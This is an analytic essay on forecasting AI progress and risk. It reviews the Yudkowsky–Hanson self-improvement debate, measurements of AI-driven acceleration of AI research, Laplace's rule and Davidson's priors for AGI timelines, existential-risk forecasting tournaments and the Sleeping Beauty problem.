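d*y*/d*t* = e<sup>*y*</sup>

If *y* starts at 0, the solution is *y* = −ln(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. One unit of time is about 26 months, so this happens around month 26. That is sooner than month 36 because, in the equation, researchers benefit from each small improvement at once instead of waiting for a full doubling.

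Yudkowsky himself pointed out that real computers cannot do infinitely many calculations in a finite time. A physical limit makes computing speed level off instead of becoming infinite, but it need not delay the earlier growth much. If chips can get at most 1,024 times faster, the researchers reach that limit about a day before month 36. Faster researchers also get past temporary obstacles sooner. A problem that needs ten years of thought would delay researchers running at 64 times human speed by only about two months.

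A step that never gets faster makes a much bigger difference. Suppose that building a factory takes 3 of the original 18 months, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten this time. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Speed compared with the start | Month reached, calendar reading | Month reached, thinking-time reading | Month reached, thinking-time reading with 3 months of building per doubling |
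|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 times | 36 | 27 | 28.5 |
| 8 times | 54 | 31.5 | 35.3 |
| 16 times | 72 | 33.8 | 40.1 |
| 1,024 times | 180 | just under 36 | 60 |

With the factory included, speed is only eight times its starting value at month 36, and the doublings settle to one about every three months. This is still very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky's example avoids this slowdown by assuming that robots speed up along with the researchers. He did not think the example was realistic, and meant it only to show what a strong feedback loop does to a growth curve.

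Hanson argued in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* that such curves are easy to produce. New companies have always had coherent stories about why their sales would explode, yet very few million-dollar investments have returned billions. Standard growth theory also contains many feedback loops. A larger population has more inventors, for example, and cheaper transport allows more specialised industries, including those that improve transport. Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google did grow explosively, so no general law forbids it. But Hanson had claimed only that finding a model that predicts explosive growth is little evidence that the growth will happen.

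### Thorstad's case against extrapolating growth

Thorstad makes a fuller version of this complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model fitted population growth to a curve that becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The model was based on plenty of data, so fitting the nearby record well was not enough to make its prediction correct.

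Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will follow such a curve for long:

- Sustained growth at these rates would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
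- Energy, money and the size of atoms set physical limits.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best steady, linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar measures.

Ideas for improving chips have also become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, Moore's law held only because the industry put far more labour and capital into research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. Neither of Yudkowsky's readings fits this history exactly, because both leave out the growing research effort. At two years per doubling, the period contains about 21 doublings, each requiring about 14% more research than the last. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. But in Yudkowsky's example, every doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. If a researcher who thinks twice as fast does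 the work of two, the intervals between doublings become 18, 10.3, 5.9 months and so on, and speed still grows without limit by about month 42. In that model, a three-month factory is a much bigger obstacle than the declining supply of ideas.

Thorstad's point about linear gains has held up less well. He invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own, measured by how long they take a person. That length was about four minutes for a leading model in March 2024. It used to double every seven months and has since been doubling roughly every four. But a system that handles tasks twice as long may not be twice as intelligent.

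Thorstad has a stronger case against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small differences in design ability can produce large differences in results. Chalmers's example was that Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person did not. Thorstad replies that the example shows this relationship at only one early point, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept rapid growth at some point and still deny that it will last through many rounds of self-improvement.

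### How the 2008 predictions have fared

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky listed what his analysis allowed and what it ruled out. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers with only partial insight would use huge amounts of hardware to bring an AI smoothly up to average human ability, and said that this would count against him to some degree. This is roughly what happened when developers trained larger and larger neural networks, which matched people at many tasks without redesigning themselves.

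Yudkowsky's prediction about generality held up better. He ruled out an economy of specialised AIs that were each expert in one field and no more capable overall than a person. He thought human-like performance in biology research, for example, would need a whole mind that could learn many other jobs. Today the same model writes software, translates and discusses biology. Yudkowsky attributed the opposite view to Hanson, though he warned that he might be misdescribing it. In 2019, Hanson did say in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general.

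Yudkowsky also argued that AIs of different designs would barely be able to trade what they had learned, which would keep the gains from self-improvement inside one system. He was mostly wrong, since developers now routinely adapt trained models that others have released and train new models on the output of existing ones. No single project has pulled far ahead of the others so far, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

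Hanson seems to have expected emulations of human brains to arrive before other human-level AI, and nobody has emulated one. In the 2019 interview he said that human-level AI was at least a century away and that the AI boom at the time looked like earlier ones. His reasons were that innovation mostly comes in many small steps and that experienced researchers did not think they were close. The steady rise in task length fits his view that progress comes in many steps, but each step has been far larger than he expected.

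Neither method did clearly better. Yudkowsky was right about generality because he reasoned causally about how minds work, as he would have advised. But he followed Hanson's rule when he made his mistaken claim about sharing. He had argued that anyone could verify that claim by looking at the AI programs of 2008, which did share very little.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky expected AI self-improvement to be either slow, because something was holding it up, or too fast for people to follow. He thought it would probably miss the narrow range in between. In 2026 it is in that range. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

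*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

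These numbers can be used for a rough version of a test that Yudkowsky proposed for Intel. He asked how much Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future, and guessed that an 18-month doubling time might become 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, removing it would cut the pace from 2 times the baseline to about 1.2 times, a drop of 40%. The feedback loop at Anthropic would therefore be much stronger than the one Yudkowsky imagined at Intel. Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky never said where a "fractional" effect ends and a "tremendous" one begins, and 40% could be either.

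A doubled pace may also be a one-time increase. Yudkowsky compared someone who spends the interest on a bond, and so has a slightly higher income from then on, with someone who reinvests the interest, whose wealth grows exponentially. One measurement cannot distinguish the two cases. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In April, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) had raised the less dramatic possibility that laboratories need ever more automation just to maintain their current pace. METR's result suggests that automation at Anthropic has, at least for now, done more than maintain the pace.

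Settling the matter requires knowing how much each gain in ability adds to the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that both sides write their assumptions about returns on research as formal curves and say which curves history rules out. Some researchers now do this. *TasteVal* (2026) describes a model in which AI can speed up algorithmic progress on its own only if research effort rises by more than 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17%, for each extra point on an index of AI ability. From reported speed-ups, the modellers estimate a rise of about 0.09, which is below that threshold.

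Their estimate leaves out research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* finds that AIs' research taste has begun to improve much faster. The computing power that an AI saves through good taste used to double every 15.7 points on the index and now doubles every 4.6 points. But the test tasks ran on a single chip and gave quick, clear results, unlike much of the research at a large laboratory.

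Evidence about bottlenecks is also mixed. METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers estimate that their productivity has risen about fourfold, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as likely too high. Bottlenecks could reduce a fourfold gain for individuals to a twofold gain for the company, but the same gap would appear without any bottleneck if the researchers overestimated their gains.

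Outsiders can do little to resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had access to it and still thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. So Yudkowsky's worry about history also applies to a company's current records. His central forecast is still untested, since it concerns an AI that can do AI research without people, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company has not reached that point.

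### Whether a theory of rational choice makes predictions

Yudkowsky looked back on the debate in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. They agreed that AI had advanced a long way without improving itself. Yudkowsky called his case for self-improvement a correct argument about the wrong subject. He said it still described what a sufficiently capable AI would do, but companies had first found a more boring way to make progress, by using far more hardware. Ngo replied that a forecast also assumes that nothing else will invalidate the abstraction it relies on or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted that if this assumption is false, the forecast is wrong, however sound the rest of the argument is.

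A theory of choice could likewise be right about every agent with one stable set of preferences and still be of little use if the agents that matter do not have such a set.

Ngo then asked about expected utility theory, in which an agent picks the option with the highest expected value. Yudkowsky uses it to predict how very capable AIs will behave. Ngo wanted examples of predictions made with the theory in advance, because people easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits data they already have. Yudkowsky offered the everyday predictions that people want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another.

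Ngo thought these predictions were too obvious to count. Yudkowsky replied that an obvious prediction can still support a theory. For example, everybody already knew that people enjoy sex, but he thought evolutionary psychology was the only theory of the mind that specifically implies it. He added that there are only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refuses to generalise from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. He claimed less certainty than a physicist would and said he watches for surprises.

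Ngo's argument is stronger here, because the everyday predictions do little to favour expected utility over its rivals. An agent that takes the first option it finds good enough also wants some things more than others, and it too will look for another way to make money when one is closed. Yudkowsky did make one more specific prediction, which is that if developers train a large network until it solves many new kinds of problem, it will tend to weigh outcomes by value and likelihood when it divides limited resources between conflicting plans. Researchers can look for this in existing systems.

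If they found it, they would have learned how capable machines choose, but not how anyone ought to choose. Yudkowsky relied on a coherence argument for the claim about how agents ought to choose. He suggested that Ngo take a few dozen sets of choices that break the theory's rules and work out how to take money from an agent who makes each set.

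## Giving a probability to something that has never happened

Coherence arguments require a forecaster's credences to fit together, but they don't specify which credences to start from. For familiar events, forecasters can start from past frequencies. An insurer, for example, can count how many drivers in a city crashed last year. Nobody can do the same for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, or for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. Forecasters still give probabilities for both, and people cite them in policy debates.

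### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable tomorrow's sunrise is for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. His method also works for an event that has never happened. Suppose someone divides the past into equal periods, such as years, and notes whether the event happened in each. The periods are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that a record with one event, in its third year, is just as probable as if that event were in its ninetieth. Bruno de Finetti later proved that anyone who believes this about an endless series of periods reasons as if the event had the same unknown chance *p* in each. Laplace assumed that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset.

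The chance that *n* periods in a row are empty is then the average of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1). For *n* + *m* periods it is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the earlier figure gives the chance that the next *m* periods are empty when the past *n* were, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). So the chance of at least one event in the next *m* periods is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

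AI became a field of research in 1956, at a meeting at Dartmouth College, and about 70 years have passed since then without AGI. The rule therefore gives a probability of 70/141, or 49.6%, that AGI will arrive in the next 70 years. If the count starts 2,000 years ago instead, the probability is 70/2,071, or 3.4%. Nothing in the formula determines which start date to use. The extra 1,930 years provide very little evidence because nobody was trying to build AGI then, although a longer record is normally better evidence.

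The years since 1956 are not exchangeable either. A handful of people worked on AI in the 1950s, and some of the world's largest companies do now. So anyone who learned that AGI had arrived in one of those 70 years would bet on a later year.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) tried to make these choices less arbitrary in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A prior is the credence someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Davidson found that moving the start of the count from 1800 to 2000 raised the rule's probability of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%. He thought it a worse fault that the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, or 99% in the first ten if the periods are months instead of years, when ambitious research projects rarely succeed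 that fast.

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. If that is 1/*N*, and failures count against success at the rate he preferred, the chance of AGI in the next *m* years becomes

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson chose *N* by looking at several reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble the new one. One was technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. That alone suggests a first-trial probability of about 1 in 76, but a list of completed technologies leaves out the ones that nobody has managed to build. Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, and called all his arguments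 for this range fairly weak.

The starting date then matters much less:

| Start of the count | AGI by 2036, Laplace's rule | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 7% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 2000 | 43% | 4.8% |

The result depends on *N* instead. If the count starts in 1956, Davidson's range for the first-trial probability gives results from 1.5% to 9%. Depending on *N* is still better than depending on the start year, because historians of technology can collect evidence on how long ambitious projects take, while no evidence would show that 1956 is the right year to start counting.

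Davidson also tried versions that don't treat each year as an equal trial. In one, equal percentage increases in research effort count as equal trials. In another, equal percentage increases in the computing power used to develop AI do. Both were growing fast, so many trials would fit into the years before 2036, and his central estimate rose to 8% in the first version and 15% in the second. He weighted the versions by intuition, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036.

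Nobody can score the 2036 forecast yet, but the years since 2021 show a weakness in the method. No AI meets Davidson's definition of AGI, so by the end of 2026 the count reaches 70 years without it, and the calendar version's chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%. The method counts each year since 2021 only as another failure, even though AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in that period. Davidson knew that the method left out all evidence of how close AI was, and he meant the result as a starting point for people to revise. The 8% estimate looks low once it is revised to include that evidence.

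### Reference classes for a catastrophe

People forecasting when AGI will arrive can at least use the record of attempts to build it. There has been no year with AGI in it, so for a catastrophe caused by AGI, *n* is 0, and Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of one in the first year, whatever the technology is like.

The usual alternative is to compare AI with something else, but the result depends heavily on the comparison. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives two examples. Someone can count about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, none of which killed everyone, and conclude that the rate is about 0%. Someone else can count about a dozen occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one. By Alexander's account the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, so the rate is about 100%.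 Laplace's rule softens these figures to about 1% and 93%, which are still far apart. Alexander argues that choosing between the two classes takes an argument about AI, which the base rate was supposed to replace.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, review the reference classes that forecasters have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They think none of these bears on the two main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroid impacts, where astronomers have seen thousands of small ones and know roughly how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any that people have witnessed. As with the colliders,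 physics supports extending the estimate beyond the record. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating in the same way from deaths caused by AI. There are too few for a good trend line, and any result would describe present technology rather than the future technology that people worry about.

### The 2022 tournament

Without a count or a model, forecasters rely on judgement. The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

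The organisers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The second bonus relied on the assumption that carefully estimating the truth is the best way to predict other people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds when there is little evidence. They add that later forecasters can now easily copy the tournament's published medians.

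The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Among specific causes, the groups differed most in percentage points on extinction caused by AI, with a median of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

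Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group substantially changed the other's views, despite having four months to argue. The researchers think this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners weighing faint clues. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result can embarrass them for decades. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run.

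Some participants give a more practical explanation. In comments on the announcement, they complain of hasty notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took over a week to arrive. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But a smaller project the institute ran later, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, had much the same result. The "concerned" group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, the "skeptical" group gave 0.12%, and neither changed its estimate much. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

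The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. Wording can also greatly change estimates of very small probabilities. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages lowered the estimated chance of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who knew the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of a thousand, which is more than the gap between the groups' medians.

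### Scoring the short-term questions

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Scores for the forecasts on these questions appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

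| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four results is between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The combined evidence is probably not much stronger than that, because all four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved quickly across the board. If they were independent, together they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts.

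The experts' record on climate technology is another reason for caution about their forecasts. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and both groups expected far too much. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast progress everywhere, and AI was the field where it happened. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

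Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or improbable events that did not occur. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but did not clearly beat the trend formula. People would most need human judgement for events with no past, where there is no trend to extend, but the tournament has not yet shown that judgement adds anything in those cases.

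### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

One reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained number is that forecaster's good record. In a later post, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. He argues that a business that relies on their figures, such as a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, will do better over the years than one that picks its own. He sees no reason to call such a figure anything other than the chance of the event, and he treats forecasts about AI the same way, though with less confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the argument for elections and even for AI benchmarks. But they would not take seriously a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at one task need not extend to a very different one.

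In a limited check, the institute compared tournament participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The short-term scores therefore don't support either side of the argument about extinction. This could mean that skill does not carry over to long-term forecasts, that 38 questions were too few, or that the participants were too similar in skill for a difference to show. The result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's remark, made before the scoring, that anyone who trusted these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'.

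The AI questions bear more directly on one part of the estimate, the probability that advanced AI arrives. Multiplying this by the probability of catastrophe if it does arrive gives the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by combining a 50% chance of arrival this century with a 0.76% chance of catastrophe after that. If the benchmarks made the superforecaster certain that the AI will arrive, the estimate would double to 0.76%, which is still only a quarter of the AI experts' median. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens after arrival, which no benchmark has tested. Participants who disagreed most about extinction agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the usual approach of waiting to see whose predictions come true will be slow to settle the disagreement.

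Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could detect a habit of overstating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never reports less than 1%. The logarithmic score penalises forecasters more heavily the less probability they gave to what happened. They calculate that under this score it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead.

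This figure is misleading because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, and most of the difference in their scores comes from luck in which questions each one gets. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. Only about a thousand of these would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the forecasters would give identical answers to the rest. Collecting a thousand such questions would take a long time, but an institute could do it. It would then know who exaggerates the chance of ordinary rare events, but not who exaggerates the chance of extinction.

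### Is refusing a number any safer?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to these probabilities mainly on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, must give a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that an expert's hunch of 10% isn't one. They don't object to such forecasts as research or as an aid to private decisions. Hickman, writing as an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy too.

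Alexander had earlier attacked a different conclusion, that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will probably be fine. He compares AI to an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would relax just because such an event has no base rate. His argument applies equally to a government that declines to estimate the risk. One reader raised a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, asking how they could know this if estimates of the risk are so unreliable.

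Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. He rightly rejects the idea that a catastrophe has a 1% chance if someone can list a hundred possible outcomes, since the list could have been longer or shorter. But the 50% also depends on a list, which contains only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Splitting "no catastrophe" into "AI helps" and "AI changes little" makes three outcomes and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Alexander does not rely on the rule in practice, because he thinks everyone knows something relevant, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

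A very small probability needs support too. In an older post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander discussed people who put the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million. In experiments with true-or-false questions, people who claimed that level of certainty were wrong about 5% of the time. To justify such certainty, he wrote, they would have to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with similar predictions and make at most one mistake. Their estimate also commits them to positions on questions they may never have considered. If there is a 10% chance that going from a rat's brain to a human's is mostly a matter of making it bigger, and a 10% chance that researchers reach the level of a rat this century, that route alone gives human-level AI a one in a hundred chance.

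Thorstad makes the opposite complaint in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism. He objects to moving from "this is not impossible" to "this has a non-trivial probability, say 1%" without new evidence. His main targets are claims about the very long-term future, such as the claim that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall ten-thousandfold and stay low for a million years. He also finds claims of near-term danger from AI poorly supported. He points out that people can invent endless strong claims about the future, such as that everyone will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most of these claims exclude one another, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities, and he would happily give the carols claim less than 10<sup>-100</sup>.

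In a comment, the philosopher Richard Chappell replied that people reasonably differ over which claims are implausible to begin with. He argued that Thorstad can't treat his own starting credences as the default and demand extensive argument only from people who don't share them.

Thorstad and Alexander disagree less than they seem to, because they have different kinds of claim in mind. Alexander accepts "one in a million" for a lottery ticket, where the other tickets account for the rest of the probability. The carols are like a ticket, one very specific future among a great many. "Advanced AI causes a catastrophe of some kind" covers a large and varied set of futures, so the number of alternatives is no reason to give it a tiny probability. But a forecaster who adds how the AI escapes control, what its goals are and how long its rule lasts should lower the probability with each added detail.

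### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who finds a figure like 3% too precise but still wants to give an estimate can give a range. In an early example, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Nielsen divided the prediction of a Singularity into three steps: human-level AI within a century, AI that rapidly improves itself, and a world changed beyond recognition. He thought a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps a probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and the third from 0.2 to 0.9, with the second and third probabilities assuming that the previous step had happened. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives just over 70%.

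A reader objected that the answer depends on the number of steps. If someone splits the last step in two and gives each half the range 0.2 to 0.9, the bottom of the overall range drops from 0.2% to 0.04%, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen replied that the two halves must multiply to the same probability as the undivided step. That is true, but it means nobody can set a range for each step by asking only what sounds reasonable.

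Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a method that separates randomness from ignorance. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four faces could have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between the two comes from the three faces you haven't seen. Someone forced to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces they have seen.

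Lohn would ask experts on AI for three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are of a catastrophe, how certain they are that there will be none, and how much they don't know. An expert who says "25%" might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and so claim to know the odds completely. Or the expert might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In both cases the evidence for a catastrophe is a third as strong as the evidence against it, but in the second case there is almost no evidence of either kind. Lohn warns that Belief (the first number) and Plausibility (the first plus the third) are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly after an analyst has combined the views of experts who contradict each other.

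Alexander thinks a single number is enough to state a probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a figure can ask. He is right about a single bet, but new evidence can affect the two probabilities differently. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another is still 50% for the fair coin, while Laplace's rule gives 11/12 for the other. People who can wait for more evidence before deciding about AI therefore need to know how much that evidence could change the probability they have been given.

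A range may not settle what to do. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk of catastrophe is above 1%. A government should then take it if the range is 2% to 10% and not if the range is 0.01% to 0.5%, but the middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, which doesn't settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that are compatible with many estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are easy to defend where they exist, but a government that adopted no others would be deciding every hard case as if the lowest estimate were correct.

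## Probability when observers can be copied

People who use probability usually take for granted that they know who they are and what day it is. A belief about who, where or when one is is called a self-locating belief. Uncertainty about such beliefs is often harmless, as when someone wakes at night and can't tell whether it is three o'clock or four. It causes trouble when the number of people one might be, or of moments it might be, depends on what one is trying to estimate, which would happen often if minds could be copied.

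### The Sleeping Beauty problem

The standard example uses a memory-erasing drug instead of copying. In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) imagines researchers who tell a woman called Beauty their plan on Sunday and then put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking feels the same to her. The problem is what credence she should have, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

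Many people answer 1/2. Her credence on Sunday was 1/2, and she seems to have learned nothing since, because she already knew that she would wake up. Others answer 1/3, because in a long series of such experiments a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Elga argued that Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/3. When she wakes, she could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails situations feel exactly alike and belong to the same course of events, so she should think them equally likely. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin without changing the problem, since they wake her on Monday either way. If she then learned that it was Monday, she would know that nobody had tossed the fair coin yet, so she should think heads and tails equally likely. All three situations therefore have the same probability,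 and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

The philosopher David Lewis defended 1/2 and rejected Elga's claim about Monday. If Beauty gives heads 1/2, she gives 1/4 each to tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday, and the remaining 1/2 and 1/4 become 2/3 and 1/3. On Lewis's view, then, she should give a probability of 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Some people who answer 1/2 avoid this result by having Beauty change her credence in heads only when she rules out a whole course of events. Learning the day does not do that, so her credence stays at 1/2. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2016) argues that a general version of this policy leads to credences that nobody could reasonably hold.

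Philosophers and physicists still defend both answers. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports 1/3 by adding a visitor, Prince Probability, who lowers his credence in heads to 1/3 when he finds Beauty awake. This is clearly right if he visits on one of the two days at random, because he is certain to find her awake after tails but has only an even chance of doing so after heads. Beauty seems to have the same evidence. But a defender of 1/2 can deny that they have learned the same thing, because he could have found her asleep and she could not. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 for both an ordinary coin and a quantum one.

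### Scoring many repetitions

The obvious test is to repeat the experiment many times and see which credence is more accurate. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, worked out what would happen if accuracy were measured by squared error, the square of the difference between Beauty's credence in heads and the truth (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

Suppose her credence in heads is always *p*. A run with heads has one waking, with an error of (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. A run with tails has two, each with an error of *p*<sup>2</sup>. If every waking counts, one run of each kind gives a total of

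(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 2*p*<sup>2</sup> = 3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p* + 1

which is lowest when *p* is 1/3. If every run counts once, using the average error of its wakings, the total is

(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + *p*<sup>2</sup> = 2*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p* + 1

which is lowest when *p* is 1/2. Halving these totals gives the expected error for a single run:

| Credence in heads | Expected error, adding up the wakings in a run | Expected error, averaging the wakings in a run |
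|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

Running the experiment would not settle the question, because everyone already agrees that half of the runs would have heads and a third of the wakings would follow heads. The dispute is over what counts as one trial. In the car park example, a single 24-hour stay would show which pricing rule was correct, but here both answers would fit the results equally well however many times the experiment was run.

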